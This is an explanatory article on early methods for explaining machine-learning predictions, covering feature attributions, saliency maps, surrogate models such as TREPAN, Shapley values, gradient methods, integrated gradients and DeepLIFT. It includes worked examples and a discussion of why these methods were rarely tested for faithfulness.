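# Early methods for explaining machine-learning predictions, and why they were so little tested: saliency maps, feature attribution and surrogate models

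## What are feature attributions, saliency maps and surrogate models?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or interpretable machine learning, is the branch of computer science that tries to explain what machine-learning models do. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms". From the 1990s to about 2018, researchers published many methods for producing such explanations. Most of the well-known ones either report which parts of the input a model relied on or fit a simpler model that gives much the same answers. The papers that introduced them often gave little evidence that the explanations were right, partly because it is hard to say what a right explanation would be.

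### A model as a function

A trained model is a function, which papers usually write as f. It takes a list of numbers, called the input features, and returns a score. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts, years in the present job and number of missed payments, and return a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the applicant will repay. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns one score for each category, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Even a small greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and a colour picture of the same size has more.

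The numbers inside f are its weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the outputs match known answers as often as possible. In the simplest models, f is a weighted sum that a person can read. If the bank's formula multiplies the number of missed payments by −0.05, two missed payments lower the score by 0.10 and affect it in no other way.

Nobody can read a deep neural network in this way, because it passes the input through many layers of such sums, with a non-linear step after most of them. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million weights and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one image. Anyone with the model's file can list all of these weights and operations, and the paper points out that such a list would be a complete explanation. It would also be useless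 to a human reader. A usable explanation has to leave out almost all of this detail, and its value depends on whether the omitted parts mattered.

### Feature attributions and saliency maps

A feature attribution is a list of numbers giving each input feature's contribution to one output of the model. Suppose the bank's model gives one applicant a score of 0.30 and a typical applicant 0.60. An attribution might divide the gap of −0.30 into −0.25 for debts, −0.10 for missed payments, +0.05 for income and 0 for years in the job. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper, notes that researchers also call these values "relevance" or "contribution".

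Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attributions formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For a model f, an input x and a reference input x′, an attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to f(x). The reference input represents the absence of information. In the loan example it is the typical applicant, and for photographs it is often a black image. The four loan contributions add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property they call completeness. Some methods lack this property, including those that use no reference input and report only the gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes when a feature changes slightly.

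A feature's "contribution" to a prediction can be defined in more than one way. Suppose a lender's score is the lower of two ratings, one for income and one for repayment history. The reference applicant has 0 on both. A new applicant has 1 for income and 3 for history, so the score rises from 0 to 1. One could credit the whole rise to income, because income limits the score to 1, or half to each rating, because neither would have raised the score alone. Sundararajan and colleagues apply two established rules to the same function, get these two answers, and call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". People can therefore disagree about the correct attribution even when the model is simple and fully known.

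A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over its pixels or regions. If a classifier labels a photograph "greyhound", one would expect the bright patches to lie on the dog. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists other names for these maps, including "sensitivity map" and "pixel attribution map".

The term "saliency map" was used earlier in vision science for a model of what catches a viewer's eye. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) traces the idea to a 1985 proposal by Koch and Ullman for a map that records how conspicuous each place in a scene is. Its example of something conspicuous is a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos. Attention moves from place to place in order of decreasing conspicuousness. *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes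 a computer system that works this way.

The two kinds of map can look alike, but they describe different things. The vision scientist's map is about where people look in a scene, which an eye-tracker can record. The map in explainable AI is about one particular classifier, and two classifiers given the same photograph may need quite different maps. From here on, "saliency map" refers only to the second kind.

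### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a small decision tree or a linear formula, fitted to imitate the outputs of a complex one. To build one for the bank, an analyst would run thousands of applications through its model, record the decisions, and fit a tree with perhaps five yes-or-no questions to those decisions. The fitting ignores whether the borrowers later repaid. Fidelity measures how often, or how closely, the surrogate's outputs match the original's. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, consider such simplified models useful for teaching professionals to predict what a complex system will decide and where it might fail.

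A surrogate with high fidelity may still reach its answers differently from the original model. Because features are often correlated, a surrogate often depends on different variables from the original, as *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns. If income and postcode are correlated, a tree that uses postcode may refuse nearly the same people as a bank model that uses income alone. A reader of the tree would wrongly conclude that the bank judges applicants by neighbourhood.

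A surrogate inevitably loses some faithfulness to the original model. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) repeats a common argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single simplified model can remain faithful under every distribution of data. A surrogate can match the original well on the data at hand and still be wrong in some rare region, and a modest shift in the data towards that region will make those errors more frequent. The bank's tree might do well on salaried applicants and then fail when more self-employed people apply, even though the bank's model hasn't changed.

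Both attributions and surrogates can be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as a bank model's refusal of one applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as which characteristics tend to favour approval. A saliency map for one photograph is local. A surrogate can be global, or it can imitate the model only for applicants who closely resemble one person.

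An explanation is post-hoc if someone computes it for a model that has already been trained, without changing the model. The tree that imitates the bank's model is post-hoc. If the bank had used a five-question tree to make its decisions in the first place, that tree would be its own explanation, and researchers would call it inherently interpretable. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise treating that label as a claim to be checked, since designers have also applied it to fairly complex networks.

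### A wrong model or a wrong map

*Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of a dog sitting behind a book. A standard classifier labels it "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, and one widely used method produces a map that highlights the area of the book and leaves out the dog. A person looking at the picture cannot tell whether the classifier relied on the book area, so that the map correctly exposes a fault in the model, or relied on the dog, as it should, and the map is wrong.

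Both possibilities are plausible. If most of the dogs in the training photographs stand on grass, grass is good evidence for "dog", and ordinary training doesn't penalise a model for using it. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) found that image classifiers rely on backgrounds, more for some categories than for others. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) describes the other possibility, in which maps highlighted the background although the object mattered far more to the network's decision.

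Researchers knew about this difficulty while the methods were still new. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty model from a faulty attribution method. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) called the problem a central impediment to designing attribution methods. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still says that a single visual inspection cannot settle the matter.

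Readers can also misinterpret the output of a method that computes its formula correctly. For example, they might take a map of how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter for a map of how much each pixel added to the score relative to a black image. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues that many post-hoc methods come with no stated interpretation of their output, which leaves readers to supply their own.

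### Faithfulness and plausibility

The dog photograph shows why researchers need two words for the quality of an explanation. Faithfulness is how truly an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. For a photograph of a dog on grass, there are four combinations:

| | Map highlights the dog | Map highlights the grass |
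|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on the dog** | Faithful and plausible | Unfaithful and implausible |
| **Model relies on the grass** | Unfaithful but plausible | Faithful but implausible |

A person inspecting the map can see what it highlights, but the explanation was meant to show what the model relies on. The most worrying case is a map that highlights the dog while the model relies on the grass, because the map gives the person no reason to check further. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that setting.

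An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with an explainer that highlights random meaningful words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations, distrust the others, and make better decisions, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the classifier reached its answers.

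Terms vary between papers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls faithfulness "soundness", and Nauta and colleagues call it "correctness". *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's definition, which separates faithfulness from a good argument for the right answer, since a sensible argument for "greyhound" may have played no part in the model's computation. Researchers now apply the same pair of terms to the explanations that language models write in prose, as in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024).

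Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, only tests that rest on unstated assumptions. One assumption is that two models that always make the same predictions must reason the same way. Another is that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, which is false for the lender who takes the lower of two ratings. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input.

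### Labels for answers, none for reasons

Ground truth is the known right answer used to check a result. Image classification has plenty of it, because people label each photograph, for example as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Researchers hold some of the labelled photographs back from training, and a model's accuracy is the share of these that it labels correctly. A benchmark is a shared task, dataset and score. It lets separate groups compare their models and see when a new model is worse than an old one, even if its inventors believe it is better.

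Explanations generally have no such labels. A person can label what is in the photograph, but not which pixels raised the classifier's score. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who could judge the faithfulness of an explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People cannot provide the labels because they lack that understanding.

Labels from the original task can't show whether a saliency map is faithful to the classifier. For example, someone could outline the dog in a photograph and score a saliency map by how much of it falls inside the outline. The outline depends only on the photograph, so it would be the same for every classifier. If a classifier relied entirely on grass, a faithful map would highlight the grass and get the worst score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls it confirmation bias to check an explanation against what people think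 the model should have used.

Nauta and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had still not agreed on how to evaluate explanations, although standard measures for predictions had long existed. Researchers could always show a few examples that looked right, which Nauta and colleagues call anecdotal evidence. Such examples can establish that a method sometimes produces plausible explanations, but not that it is faithful to the model.

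## Where did these methods come from before deep learning?

Neural networks were small in the early 1990s, often with a single layer of hidden units (intermediate sums) between the inputs and the output, but users already complained that they could not tell why a network gave a particular answer. Some researchers responded by scoring the inputs for importance, an early form of feature attribution. Others fitted rules or a decision tree to the network's answers, producing a global surrogate model.

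### Importance from the weights alone

Garson published a much-copied importance measure in 1991, in the magazine *AI Expert*. It applies to a network with one hidden layer and needs only the weights. Write wⱼᵢ for the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ for the weight from hidden unit j to the output. Garson's method divides the size of each vⱼ among the inputs, in proportion to the sizes of their weights into that unit, and adds up each input's shares:

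Qᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · |wⱼᵢ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖ|

Dividing Qᵢ by the sum of Q over all inputs gives a percentage. The percentages describe the whole network, so a bank using it would get the same percentages for every applicant.

The vertical bars discard the weights' signs, which can make the answer badly wrong. Suppose a loan network has two hidden units, and its output is the first unit minus the second. Income enters both units with weight 2, while debts enter the first with weight −1 and the second with weight 1. Garson's method gives income 67% of the importance and debts 33%. But income raises the output through the first unit and lowers it through the second. If the hidden units respond roughly in proportion to their inputs, these two effects cancel and only debts matter.

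Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, noted that Garson's measure doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the output, and leaves out how steeply each hidden unit responds. They proposed a measure that approximates the gradient and tried it on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, trained on 36 MBA students' judgements about launching new products. Both measures ranked the firm's market position first, but Garson's ranked the firm's financial strength second, while theirs ranked the cost of developing the market second. Three other statistical techniques ranked expected growth in demand first, and Mak and Blanning wrote that the reason was unclear. Each of those techniques had fitted its own model, so its ranking could have been right for that model. The disagreement over second place is harder to justify, because both measures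 described the same network.

Ecologists had the same difficulty. A 2003 review compared eight methods on a real dataset, where nobody knew the true importance of the variables. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, simulated data with relationships they had defined, so they could compare each method's ranking of the variables with the true one. The best method, the Connection Weight Approach, scored an average similarity of 0.92, and the others scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's method, the one ecologists used most, came last. The Connection Weight Approach multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products with their signs. In the loan example, it gives income 0 and debts −2.

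The test judged each method against the relationships in the data rather than those the networks had learned, so a method that described a network faithfully would have been marked down if the network had learned the wrong relationship. It is hard to see why that would favour one method so strongly. A better reason for caution is that researchers now commonly call the winner the Olden method, as *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* (2024) notes, so a comparison by someone other than Olden would be more convincing. Simulated data appeared again in the same journal, in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007). Garson's method nevertheless remained in use. Chemists used it in 2025 in *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, and it appears again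 in a 2026 paper, *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality*.

### Saliency maps of brain scans

*Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995) applied the idea of input importance to images. The researchers had two sets of 64 brain scans, each set from eight people scanned eight times. One network predicted how fast a person was moving their eyes, and another predicted whether the person was resting or doing a finger exercise. The researchers masked out all but 34,863 of the 786,432 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) in each scan.

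They defined a voxel's saliency as the rise in the network's training error when that voxel is removed and the network is retrained. Retraining once per voxel was not feasible, so they left that step out, arguing that removing one voxel among so many correlated neighbours would hardly change the weights. They then estimated the rise in error from the slope and curvature of the error function. In three slices of the brain, the estimates looked almost identical to exact values, but those values were also calculated without retraining, so the comparison could not show whether leaving it out mattered.

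Two examples were the only evidence that the maps were right. The eye-movement map highlighted the visual cortex, in agreement with two other analyses of the same scans, and the finger-exercise map highlighted the primary sensory-motor cortex. Both results are plausible, but matching what brain researchers expected does not show that the maps were faithful to the networks. Unlike most later saliency maps, these were global, with each summarising a network's errors over all 64 scans.

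### Rules extracted from networks

Rule extraction turns a trained network into statements such as "if missed payments exceed two and debts exceed income, refuse". By 1995 there were enough techniques for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to publish a survey and critique of them. They classified the techniques by the form of the rules, by whether the technique looked inside the network or only at its answers, by whether it needed a special kind of network, and by its computing cost. They also set out four criteria for the quality of the rules:

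- accuracy, meaning how well the rules classify new examples;
- fidelity to the network's answers;
- consistency, meaning whether rules extracted after separate training runs classify new examples in the same way;
- comprehensibility, which they judged by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Separating accuracy from fidelity was useful because a rule set that corrects the network's mistakes classifies more accurately but explains the network less faithfully. The criteria do not cover whether the rules produce their outputs in the same way as the network.

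Many of the techniques worked only on particular networks. RULEX, for example, needed a network built from special units and trained with some of its weights fixed, according to the overview *Understanding the data*. A method that used only the network's outputs would avoid such restrictions.

### TREPAN, step by step

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, published in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, grows a decision tree from a trained network's predictions. It first runs every training example through the network and replaces the example's label with the network's prediction.

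TREPAN can also make up new examples and run them through the network. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data near the bottom of the tree, where few training examples arrive, but TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples, real or made up, to choose each question. It makes up an example by drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, within the limits set by the answers higher in the tree. Because it draws the features separately, it can produce unlikely combinations, such as a very low income with enormous debts. Some of the tree's questions may therefore reflect how the network treats applicants the bank will never see.

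TREPAN chooses a question by first finding the single yes-or-no condition that best separates the network's answers. It then tries adding conditions to form an "m-of-n" question, such as whether at least two of these three hold: high debts, more than one missed payment, less than a year in the present job. It keeps an addition only if it improves the separation.

TREPAN next decides which node (branching point) of the tree to expand. For each candidate node n it calculates

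f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of examples that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that 40% of examples reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. A node that only 10% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. It stops splitting a node when a statistical test indicates that at least 95% of the examples there get the same answer from the network. In the experiments it also stopped once the tree had 15 questions.

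Craven and Shavlik then measured fidelity as the percentage of held-out examples on which the tree and the network agreed. They used four datasets and compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the original labels.

| Task | Examples | Features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
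| DNA promoters | 468 | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, and significantly more accurate on all but the promoter task. Their fidelity is harder to interpret, because two good classifiers often agree just by both being right. On the promoter task, which has two classes, a network and a tree with these accuracies would agree on about 81% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The measured 85.7% is only slightly higher. For heart disease the same calculation gives about 72%, so the measured 94.1% is real evidence that the tree imitated the network. Craven and Shavlik gave no fidelity figures for the C4.5 trees, which would have shown how much querying the network helped.

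They judged comprehensibility by tree size, because they had no good way to measure it directly. On the protein-coding task, the TREPAN trees averaged 10 questions, while the C4.5 trees averaged 155. No people took part in the test. Another article, *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, applied TREPAN to one network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark.

### Explaining one prediction at a time

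A decision tree that describes the whole model may not help an applicant much if they want to know why they were refused. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published a method for explaining single predictions of any classifier. It compares the prediction for a case with the average prediction when one feature's value is unknown, and treats the difference as that feature's contribution.

This can fail when two features are redundant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of a model that computes the OR of two inputs, both equal to 1. Hiding either input alone leaves the answer at 1, so the 2008 method gives both a contribution of zero, although together they determine the answer.

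Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy was to consider every subset of the features. With both inputs unknown, and 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the expected answer is 3/4. Knowing either input raises it to 1. The two inputs share this rise of 1/4 equally, so each gets 1/8. The general rule is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so they estimated the contributions by random sampling. In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature keep 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the exact value.

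They used 23 datasets. Eight were synthetic sets of 2,000 examples with four to eight features, designed for testing explanation methods. Fourteen came from a public repository and ranged from 101 to 12,960 examples, and the last covered 849 cancer patients, with 13 features each. The systematic experiments measured running time and sampling error, which tests the approximation, not the explanations. For the explanations, they showed individual examples and reported, without giving numbers, that cancer doctors found these explanations very useful.

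Some of those examples could show whether an explanation described the model or only the true pattern in the data. In one synthetic set, the class depends on whether an odd number of three features equal 1. Logistic regression cannot represent that rule, so a faithful explanation of such a model should give the features almost no influence, and the method's explanation did. In another set, the features were pure noise, but a more flexible model had overfitted them, and the explanation correctly showed large contributions from those features.

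Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used the gradient of the predicted probability as the explanation. If p(x) is the probability of a class, the explanation of a case x₀ is the vector ∇p(x₀). A positive entry means that a small increase in that feature raises the probability. The vector can be zero even when a feature decides the class, for instance in the middle of a cluster where the probability peaks.

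Some classifiers output labels without probabilities. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a second classifier to imitate the first and took the second's gradient, combining attribution with a surrogate. They accepted that two classifiers agreeing on every label would get the same explanation. If one used income and the other a correlated postcode, that explanation would be unfaithful to at least one of them.

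Two of their three demonstrations were small. One used the 150 flowers of the Iris dataset, with four measurements each, and the other used 200 images of handwritten twos and eights, each 16 by 16 pixels. The third used 6,512 chemical compounds, described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and a model that predicted whether a compound causes mutations. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures were harmful and five were protective. On 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten harmful ones had mostly positive gradients and all five protective ones had negative gradients. The results held on ten other random splits of the data. The explanations also showed that one harmful substructure, the epoxide, has little effect in steroids, which chemists had reported in 1983.

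Such close agreement would be unlikely unless both the model and the explanations were broadly right. Baehrens and colleagues blamed the one exception on the model, because very few compounds contained that substructure, but the mismatch by itself could equally have come from the explanation method.

### What carried over into deep learning

Later researchers reused much of the mathematics. They applied class gradients to image classifiers, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended Štrumbelj and Kononenko's Shapley method to cover a range of other explanation methods. LIME, also from 2016, queries a model much as TREPAN does but fits its surrogate around a single prediction.

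The standards of evidence carried over less well, although formal axioms survived. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had shown that the feature contributions their method computed add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and Sundararajan and colleagues required a similar property, completeness, in 2017. Tests with known answers did not become a shared standard, and researchers still had no shared standard in 2022.

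Part of the reason is practical. Štrumbelj and Kononenko needed more than an hour to explain one prediction of a slow model with 279 features, and even a small image has far more features than that. Their check with logistic regression also depended on knowing what such a model cannot learn, and nobody could know this in advance for a deep image classifier.

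## How do gradient-based saliency maps work?

Baehrens and colleagues had used the gradient to explain models with at most a few hundred inputs. From 2013, researchers applied it to deep image classifiers, which took in more than 100,000 numbers per photograph, and drew the result as a saliency map. The calculation is short, but it can miss features that mattered to the prediction, and the maps look noisy. Most methods from the next four years changed the gradient, averaged it or replaced it with something similar.

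### The gradient of a class score

An image classifier computes a raw score for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities in a final step called softmax. The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one for each input number. If making one pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the "greyhound" score from 12.00 to 12.03, the slope for that pixel is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. A slope of −3 would mean that the same change lowers the score by 0.03.

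Measuring every slope this way would take at least one run of the network per pixel. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, finds them all in one pass from the output back to the input. If a pixel changes a hidden unit at a rate of 2, and that unit changes the score at a rate of 5, the pixel changes the score through that unit at a rate of 2 × 5 = 10. Backpropagation adds up these products over all routes from the pixel to the score. A saliency map uses the slopes for the pixels and keeps the weights, which training would adjust, fixed.

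Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model that is just a weighted sum, S(I) = wᵀI + b. Here I is the list of pixel values, w holds one weight per pixel value, and b is a constant. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel affects the score. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to one particular photograph I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

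S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The weights of this approximation are the slopes from backpropagation. A colour photograph has three slopes per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the pixel's saliency is the largest of the three, ignoring signs. Slopes of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 give a saliency of 0.7. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

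The resulting numbers show which pixels would change the score most if changed slightly, but not how much each pixel contributed to the score. In the score S = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 10, the slopes are 3 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, yet x₁ contributes only 0.3 of the total score of 1.3 and x₂ contributes 1.0. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives 0.3 and 1.0. For a weighted sum, these products are the contributions relative to an input of all zeros.

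A user of the plain gradient must choose a class and decide whether to keep the signs, how to combine the colour channels, and whether to use the raw score or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score, because a class's probability can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

Most of these networks use a ReLU (rectified linear unit) as their non-linear step. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Its slope is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so backpropagation passes a signal through the units whose input was positive for this photograph and blocks it at those whose input was negative.

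Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, took another route to similar pictures. They wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had activated a particular unit deep inside the network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where the filter's pattern occurs. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, sets every activation in a layer to zero except the chosen one and sends that one backwards, reversing each step of the original network:

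- It reverses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small area, by putting that number back in the position it came from. The forward run records these positions, called switches.
- It applies a ReLU to the backward signal, on the reasoning that the original feature maps contained no negative numbers and the reconstruction shouldn't either.
- It applies the same filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

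Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet handles the pooling and filter steps in the same way as backpropagation, so the two methods differ only at the ReLUs. There, the deconvnet passes the backward signal only if it is positive, whether or not the unit was active in the forward pass.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling. It had no switches for the deconvnet to use, and the deconvnet did not produce sharp, recognisable pictures from the network's higher layers. Their alternative, guided backpropagation, passes a signal back through a unit only if the unit was on and the signal is positive.

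A small example shows how much this matters. Let

S = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, so S = 6 + 0 − 5 = 1. In the table, z is the number that enters each ReLU on the way forward, and R is the signal that reaches it on the way back.

| Unit | z | R | Gradient passes | Deconvnet passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
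| ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Result for (x₁, x₂) | | | (1, −3) | (−1, 1) | (2, −2) |

Raising x₁ from 4 to 4.1 raises S from 1 to 1.1, so the slope is 1, which matches the gradient. The deconvnet gets the sign wrong for both inputs because it sends a signal through a unit that was off. Guided backpropagation gets the signs right but the sizes wrong because it drops the unit that lowers the score. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that neither method computes a true gradient.

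It is therefore unclear what the numbers from these two methods measure. They outline a pattern in the photograph connected to the chosen unit, but they do not show how the unit or the score would respond to a change in the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, regard the loss of negative influences as a clear drawback of both. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, report that a later theoretical analysis of simplified networks found a more serious problem: both methods roughly reconstruct the input image, whether or not its details mattered to the decision. The user chooses the unit or class to trace, and the deconvnet also needs switches for networks with max-pooling.

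### When the gradient is zero

The plain gradient is at least an exact answer to a clear question, but it describes only very small changes. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

A model with a single input, x, outputs 0 at x = 0. Its output rises steadily to 1 at x = 1 and stays there for every larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map would give x a score of 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Gradient × input also gives 2 × 0 = 0.

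Researchers call this saturation. A bank's model would saturate if its score rose with income up to €30,000 and then levelled off. For an applicant who earns €60,000, the slope for income would be zero. A slightly higher income would not change the score, but it would be wrong to tell the applicant that income had played no part in it.

Taking the gradient of a class's probability instead of its raw score can make saturation worse. The slope of the probability p with respect to that score is p(1 − p), which shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

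### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by collecting the gradient along the whole line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature i the attribution

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The number α runs from 0, at the reference input, to 1, at the actual input. With a black reference image, α = 0.5 gives the photograph at half brightness. The integral averages the slope over all these versions, and the formula multiplies that average by the total change in the feature.

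For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with reference 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line between them and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the change in input, 2, gives 1, which is how much the output rose.

In practice, a computer averages the slopes at a limited number of points. Five equally spaced points on this line, at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, have slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an attribution of 0.8. The attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′) = 1, so the shortfall of 0.2 means more points are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

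They argued for the method from axioms, which are properties that they thought any attribution method should have:

- Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the reference differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. If the output never depends on a feature, that feature must get zero.
- Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their insides are arranged.
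- Completeness means that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry preservation means that two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the reference.

The plain gradient fails the first part of sensitivity, as the saturated network shows. Integrated gradients satisfies all five axioms, but so do some other methods. An older theorem from economics implies that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a straight or curved path from the reference to the input, satisfy the axioms other than symmetry preservation. The straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. If averaging over several paths is allowed, the Shapley value also satisfies all five. In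 the earlier lender example, integrated gradients credited income alone while the Shapley value split the credit, and the axioms do not determine which is better.

The user's most important choice is the reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows its effect using the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), each feature gets an attribution of 1/2. With the reference (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because only x₂ differs from the reference. Both results are correct, but they explain the change in output from different references.

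If the reference image is black, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel in a photograph, so a dog's black nose gets an attribution of zero however much the classifier relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has a score near zero and contains no information. They thought a black image gave cleaner pictures of edges than random noise, though neither contains any objects. Later variants average over many training images or start from a blurred copy of the photograph. Averaging removes the dependence on one arbitrary image, but the result then depends on which collection of images the user picked.

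### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, published in its full form in 2017, also compares the input with a reference but does not need hundreds of steps. It runs the network on both and notes how much each unit's value changed. On the way back it uses the ratio between the change in a unit's output and the change in its input, where backpropagation would use the slope. Sarpong and Commey call this the Rescale rule. If z is the number that enters a ReLU for the actual input and z′ the number for the reference, the ratio is

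(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′)) / (z − z′).

In the saturated network, as x goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input, which gives (−1) / (−2) = 0.5, whereas the slope at x = 2 is 0. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the ratio stays 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives 1. This is the same value that integrated gradients gives, but DeepLIFT computes it with one backward pass.

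DeepLIFT takes the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a reference input, and divides that difference among the features. The user chooses the reference and which rule to apply, since DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, for positive and negative effects that offset each other.

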